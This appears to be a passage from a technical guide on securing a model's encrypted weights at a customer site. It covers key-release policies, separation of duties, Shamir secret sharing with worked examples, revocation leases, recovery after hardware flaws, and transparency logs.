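The broker releases the model's key to any machine that meets the policy, so someone who can rewrite the policy can get the key without attacking a TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone allowed to edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights. In their example, an attacker takes over a model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and the matching key in Amazon's KMS, adds themselves to the key's policy, and uses the KMS to decrypt the weights.

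An attacker might get such an account by deceiving an employee, infecting a workstation, finding a leaked access token or recruiting an insider. Keeping the KMS on the owner's premises leaves fewer people worth attacking, but those people have the same power. If one of the owner's administrators conspired with a technician at the bank, who already has the encrypted model on disk, the administrator could add the technician's laptop to the policy.

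A record of policy changes would show the edit, but the weights would probably be stolen before anyone read the record. Someone else therefore has to approve a change before it takes effect.

### Separating the powers

Editing the policy is the most direct way to misuse the system, but other routine tasks also give someone power over the key:

| Power | How one person could misuse it | Keep it apart from |
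| --- | --- | --- |
| Approving images | Approve a VM image that copies the weights out | Building images, enrolling chips |
| Accepting firmware | Readmit a version with a published flaw | Enrolling chips, running the servers |
| Enrolling chips | Add a server they control | Approving images, accepting firmware |
| Editing the policy | Remove any condition | Restoring backups, access to the encrypted weights |
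| Restoring backups | Load the wrapping key into a device with weaker rules | Editing the policy |

Someone who can both approve images and enrol chips can approve a program that exports the weights and run it on their own server. Someone who controls firmware and enrolment could enrol a server with old firmware and use a published attack to break into the approved VM. Someone who can edit the policy and restore backups can set up a second KMS that releases the key to anyone, and the log of the real KMS will show nothing unusual.

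Separation of duties isn't enough to protect enrolment. Someone who has extracted a chip's attestation key can forge a report with any image and firmware version once the chip is enrolled, so enrolling it is the only step they have left. Enrolment and policy changes should each require two people.

In NVIDIA's design, the key-release authority holds several of these powers. The model owner sets the release conditions, but the authority enforces them, so a dishonest administrator there could apply different ones. An owner who adopts this design should divide the authority's work among several people.

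The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for dual authorization (approval by two people), especially for operations involving the most sensitive models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The draft describes this as particularly important because private companies can't vet their employees as thoroughly as an intelligence service. It also quotes NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty among staff, which makes collusion harder.

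The draft allows either approval software or a cryptographic mechanism to enforce the rule. With approval software alone, an administrator of its server may be able to mark their own request as approved. An HSM that accepts a new policy only with two officers' signatures is harder to bypass. The HSM must also require the same two signatures to change the list of officers or the number of signatures needed, or an administrator could first reduce that number to one.

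### Quorums and Shamir's scheme

A quorum rule requires any k of n people to act together. For approvals, each person can sign with their own key. Dividing a secret key among them is harder. If the owner cut a 256-bit key in half, a thief with one half would only have to guess the other 128 bits, and losing either half would make the key useless.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about 11 scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution gives each scientist a single number instead.

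For a quorum of two, the scheme uses a straight line. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each holder receives the height at another value of x. Any two holders can work out the line and find the secret, but one holder can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To keep the numbers in a fixed range, the scheme divides each result by a prime number and keeps the remainder.

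Suppose the prime is 17 and the secret is 7. The owner picks a random slope, here 5, and computes 7 + 5x:

- At x = 1, the result is 12, so the first share is 12.
- At x = 2, it is 17, which leaves 0.
- At x = 3, it is 22, which leaves 5.

Any two holders can recover the secret:

- Holders 1 and 2 find a slope of 0 − 12 = −12, which is 5 after adding 17. Going back one step from 12 gives 12 − 5 = 7.
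- Holders 2 and 3 find a slope of 5 − 0 = 5. Going back two steps from 0 gives −10, which is 7 after adding 17.
- Holders 1 and 3 find that the line changes by 5 − 12 = −7, or 10, over two steps. The slope is again 5, and 12 − 5 = 7.

Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12, and if it were 1, the slope would be 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so holder 1 can learn nothing about the secret from this share, however much computing power it has. For a quorum of k, the owner uses a random polynomial of degree k − 1 instead of a line.

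Requiring every key holder to take part protects best against theft, but one holder's mistake can then make the secret unrecoverable. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptography, divided the key for its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three to decrypt the result. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee permanently lost his key and the association had to annul the election. Turner, in the news site DIGIT, reports that the association then changed its rules to require only two of the three trustees and adopted clearer written procedures. The association could rerun its election, but a model owner who lost a key this way might have to retrain the model.

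### Using a key without rebuilding it

Shamir proposed using the scheme in a machine that signs company cheques. Three executives insert cards containing their shares, and the machine rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. Shamir points out that the machine holds no secret, so it needs no protection against inspection. It does need protection against alteration, because a modified machine could keep the rebuilt key, and the executives would lose control of that key.

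In a threshold operation, each holder computes with their own share and someone combines the results, without anyone rebuilding the key. Suppose the secret 7 is a private key, and unwrapping the data key requires the remainder of 8⁷ after division by 103. The remainders of successive powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps, and 17 is also the prime used for the shares.

1. Holder 1 has share 12 and computes 8¹². The remainder is 81.
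2. Holder 2 has share 0 and computes 8⁰, which is 1.
3. For these two holders, the secret is twice the first share minus the second. Doubling a power means squaring the result, and subtracting means dividing, so the combined answer is 81² / 1 = 6,561. Its remainder is 72.

Computing 8⁷ directly gives 2,097,152, which also leaves a remainder of 72, so nobody had to know the 7 to get the right result. As in the toy RSA example, an observer could work back from 81 to the share of 12 only because the numbers are so small.

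For the bank's model, each holder could be a separate device with its own verifier and its own copy of the policy. Each device would check the VM's evidence and encrypt its partial result to the VM's temporary public key, and the VM would combine the results in protected memory. An administrator who changed the policy on one device would get only one partial result. This wouldn't stop someone with a copied attestation key, because the same forged report would pass every verifier's check.

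Threshold operations are still at an early stage of standardisation. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) ask researchers to submit schemes for operations such as RSA decryption and AES. The results must be interchangeable with those of the ordinary operation, so an owner should be able to split an existing key without re-encrypting everything. NIST scheduled a third round of preview talks, with 24 presentations, for September and October 2026. Full submissions and public analysis come afterwards.

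### Recovering from a loss

Every way of restoring access is also a way to get the key, so the owner has to plan recovery before an outage, when there will be pressure to get the service running again.

A server can seal a key, which means encrypting it so that only the same chip running the same software can decrypt it. If the chip fails, the sealed copy can no longer be decrypted. The bank can replace the server, and the owner then enrols the new chips and lets the broker release the key again. But a bank employee could falsely report a server as dead to get a second one enrolled, so the owner should first remove the old chips from the list and have someone inspect the replacement as thoroughly as the original.

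If the KMS runs inside the TEE, the sealed copy of the key may be the only copy. To avoid this, several TEEs can check each other's attestation evidence and then share the key. But then breaking into any one of them exposes the key they all share, as the interposer attack on Secret Network showed.

An HSM's defences can destroy the key they protect. Unmitigated Risk describes IBM's 4758, which erased its keys if someone opened or drilled the case or exposed it to extreme temperatures, so a fire could also erase them. A second HSM in another building restores service, but gives thieves and dishonest staff a second target. The backup must enforce the same release rules as the original.

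If the broker is unavailable, VMs that already have the key can keep running, but a server that restarts can't load the model. A standby broker solves this if its policy is always up to date. Otherwise an attacker can send requests to whichever broker still accepts a withdrawn image. The owner should never let servers skip the check when the broker is unreachable, because the bank controls its own network and could cut off the broker at any time.

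When a key holder leaves a group with a quorum of two out of three, the two remaining holders can carry on and create a share for a successor. But nobody can be sure that the person who left destroyed every copy of their share. Shamir proposed drawing a new line through the same secret. With a slope of 3, the shares become 10, 13 and 16. If a thief combines the old first share, 12, with the new second share, 13, the result is 11 instead of the secret, 7.

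The old shares still work with one another, so the remaining holders have to destroy their old ones. If two people have left and each might have kept a share, the owner should assume that together they can rebuild the old key. The owner then needs a new wrapping key and has to destroy every copy it can reach of the data keys wrapped under the old one.

### Backups, ceremonies and emergency access

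HSMs can typically export a key as an encrypted backup that another HSM can import. The owner can use Shamir's scheme to split the key that encrypts the backup into shares, and store the shares in different places. A thief then has to steal both the backup and a quorum of shares.

Organisations create and restore such keys in a key ceremony, a meeting that follows a written script in front of witnesses. ICANN holds ceremonies for the key that signs the top level of the internet's domain name system. It publishes the script and broadcasts the event. At least three of a site's seven officers must be present to unlock the HSM. A model owner wouldn't broadcast its ceremony, but it could invite an auditor or someone from the bank. The witnesses should compare the HSM's serial number and firmware version with the script before anyone enters a share.

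Restoring a backup can also undo a revocation. If the owner withdrew approval for an image in June and restores the KMS from a March backup, the image is approved again. The owner can prevent this by numbering its policies and storing the latest number outside the backup, so that a restored KMS won't start with an older policy. When the owner destroys an old key, it also has to destroy the copies in its backups.

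Emergency access, often called break-glass access, lets an administrator bypass the normal rules during an outage. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that this is dangerous in AI services because it is very hard to limit what administrators do while they use such access. Ransomware groups look for administrators' credentials for the same reason. An administrator backing up a failing server could also copy users' data by mistake. Apple therefore leaves remote login and debugging tools out of its AI servers, with no exception for severe incidents.

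Apple can do this because its servers hold no user data worth recovering. Each server generates a new disk-encryption key at every restart, which makes anything written earlier unreadable. The bank's server is also disposable, because the owner keeps the encrypted model and the wrapped key elsewhere, so it shouldn't have an emergency login either. The only part of the system that may need emergency access is the store of master keys, and a quorum can provide it through a ceremony.

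NIST warns that dual authorization carries risks when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. An owner can avoid most of this problem by requiring a quorum to grant access but letting a single duty officer stop all key releases at once. Nobody can reverse a mistaken release, but a quorum can end the outage caused by a mistaken or malicious stop within hours.

### Withdrawing approval

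Approved lists tend to grow because an owner who fixes a bug in its VM image adds the new measurement and can easily forget to remove the old one. A bank administrator who kept the old image can then start it on the enrolled server with current firmware. The evidence is genuine and meets every condition, so the broker releases the key, and the administrator uses the old image's published bug to read the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" and describe it as potentially devastating.

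The owner may forget to remove an old image from the approved list, so each approval can have an expiry date and lapse unless someone renews it. The owner should stagger these dates, or one missed renewal could stop every customer's servers from restarting.

Removing an image from the list doesn't affect VMs that already have the key, so the owner also needs a lease, a renewable time limit on the key like the one in OPAQUE's draft. A shorter lease stops revoked VMs sooner but makes the service less able to survive broker outages. If the lease lasts 24 hours and each VM renews it after 12, a revoked VM can continue for up to 24 hours, and the service can survive an outage of at least 12 hours. With a two-hour lease renewed after one hour, a revoked VM can continue for only two hours, but the service can't survive an outage much longer than an hour. For the bank's model, a day seems reasonable,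 because the duty officer can also ask the bank to shut the server down. The owner of a more dangerous model should choose a shorter lease and run more than one broker.

The VM's own software has to enforce a lease, so the lease gives good protection against an approved image that the owner has retired, but very little once an attacker controls the VM.

Key rotation, the regular replacement of keys, is most useful for keys that become useless to a thief once replaced. If the owner replaces the broker's signing key and VMs stop accepting the old one, a thief with the old key can no longer impersonate the broker. The VM's image contains the matching public key, so this change requires a new image and a new approved measurement. Replacing the data key requires re-encrypting the whole model. This keeps the model from a thief who has the old key but no copy of the old files, so it is worth doing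 after an employee with access to keys has left.

### Recovering a fleet after a hardware flaw

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw such as Mior, the new firmware raises the version numbers in the attestation evidence, and the owner can raise the minimum in its policy. An owner with one server can stop it, update it and restart it. But if the model runs on 100 servers at several customers, who together can update 20 a day, the full update takes five days. If the owner raises the minimum immediately, servers that haven't been updated can't renew their leases. If the owner waits until all are updated, the last ones stay vulnerable for those five days, and an attacker needs only one vulnerable server.

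A gradual recovery could proceed as follows:

1. The owner stops enrolling machines with the old firmware.
2. Customers update their spare servers first and move the model onto them.
3. As each server reports the new version, the owner raises the minimum for that chip, so the operator can't return it to the old firmware and still get the key.
4. The owner sets a deadline for the remaining servers and stops immediately any whose operator it has reason to suspect.
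5. At the deadline, it raises the minimum for the whole fleet and deletes the exceptions.

The fourth step is necessary because some customers pose more risk than others. If a host administrator can exploit a software flaw, a server in the suspected party's own building should stop as soon as the flaw is public, even if no fix exists. The owner also shouldn't wait for the manufacturer to mark old firmware as untrusted, since vulnerable SGX platforms kept their trusted status for months.

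After updating an unpatched server, the owner should replace every secret that was on it, including TLS keys, passwords for other services and the keys for stored logs, because an attacker may already have copied them. Replacements sent to the server before the update could be stolen too. A stolen attestation key for the old version usually can't sign reports for the new one, since the processor derives a different key for each version. The weights may also have been stolen already, and the owner can only estimate how likely that is from how long the flaw existed, who had access and what the release log shows.

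Some flaws cannot be fixed. In March 2026, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. The key is stored in the chip's fuses, so no update can change it. Gemini Lake is a low-power chip for cheap computers, but if the same happened to a server processor, the owner would have to remove every affected chip from its list of accepted chips.

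### Transparency logs

A quorum can't prevent a secret change that its members agree to, and the bank has no vote in the owner's quorum. A transparency log lets outsiders see what has changed. It is a public list, and the operator can add entries but can't remove any without being detected.

The log uses a hash tree like the one that protects the VM's disk. If R₄ is the root for the first four entries, then after two more, with hashes h₅ and h₆, the root is

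R₆ = H(R₄ ‖ H(h₅ ‖ h₆))

An auditor who kept R₄ can check the new root without rereading the whole log, by computing R₆ from R₄ and H(h₅ ‖ h₆) and comparing the result with the root that the operator now publishes. If the operator had altered the second entry, the two would differ. Auditors also have to compare the roots they have each received, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show each to different people.

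Apple publishes the measurements of all code that runs on its AI servers in such a log. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. If Apple or an intruder built a version to spy on one user, it would have to be in the log to receive that user's requests, and researchers could find it there. Apple also promises to publish each software image within 90 days of its log entry, or when the related software updates become available if that is sooner. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announces tools and documentation that let outsiders check the system.

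Apple's log is effective because the user's device checks it. If only the servers checked it, someone who controlled them could skip the check. Users still rely on Apple for the device's software, and a measurement may be in the log for weeks before anyone can examine the corresponding image.

Discovering a malicious image after 90 days is too late to protect the weights. The owner can require the broker to wait until a policy change has been in the log for, say, 48 hours before applying it, which gives the bank, an auditor or another of the owner's officers time to object. Changes that only remove permissions can take effect immediately. Urgent security fixes are harder, because the old image is vulnerable while the new one waits. The owner then has to choose between suspending service for two days and getting emergency approval from a larger quorum than usual.

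Whatever holds the key has to check the log. An administrator who can send commands directly to the HSM can bypass both the broker and the log. Separate devices that each hold a share of the wrapping key offer better protection, because each can check the log before it contributes its share.

### Losing a key or having it stolen

More copies of a key make it harder to lose and easier to steal. To see how a quorum changes this, assume that each share has a 5% chance per year of being lost and a 2% chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent:

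| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 5% | 2% |
| Three full copies | 0.01% | 5.9% |
| Any 2 of 3 shares | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All 3 of 3 shares | 14% | 0.001% |
| Any 3 of 5 shares | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| Any 4 of 5 shares | 2.3% | 0.0001% |

A quorum of two out of three protects against both loss and theft better than a single copy, and three out of five is better still. The table understates the risk for every quorum because it assumes that losses and thefts are independent. Holders who work in one office can lose their shares in the same fire, and colleagues may collude. The owner should choose holders in different places who don't report to the same manager.

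Raising the threshold from three out of five to four out of five reduces the risk of theft but increases the risk of losing the key by much more. On these figures, the change is worthwhile only if a theft would do about 280 times as much harm as losing the key. That might be true of a model that could help someone build a weapon, but not of an ordinary commercial one.

The choice is easier for the bank's copy, because the owner can always encrypt the model again from its master copy. Losing the bank's key means a few hours of work and some downtime, so that key needs no emergency copy outside the owner's KMS. Only the key to the master copy justifies a backup, a ceremony and a quorum. The owner should keep that key offline so that a customer's outage can't become a reason to use it.
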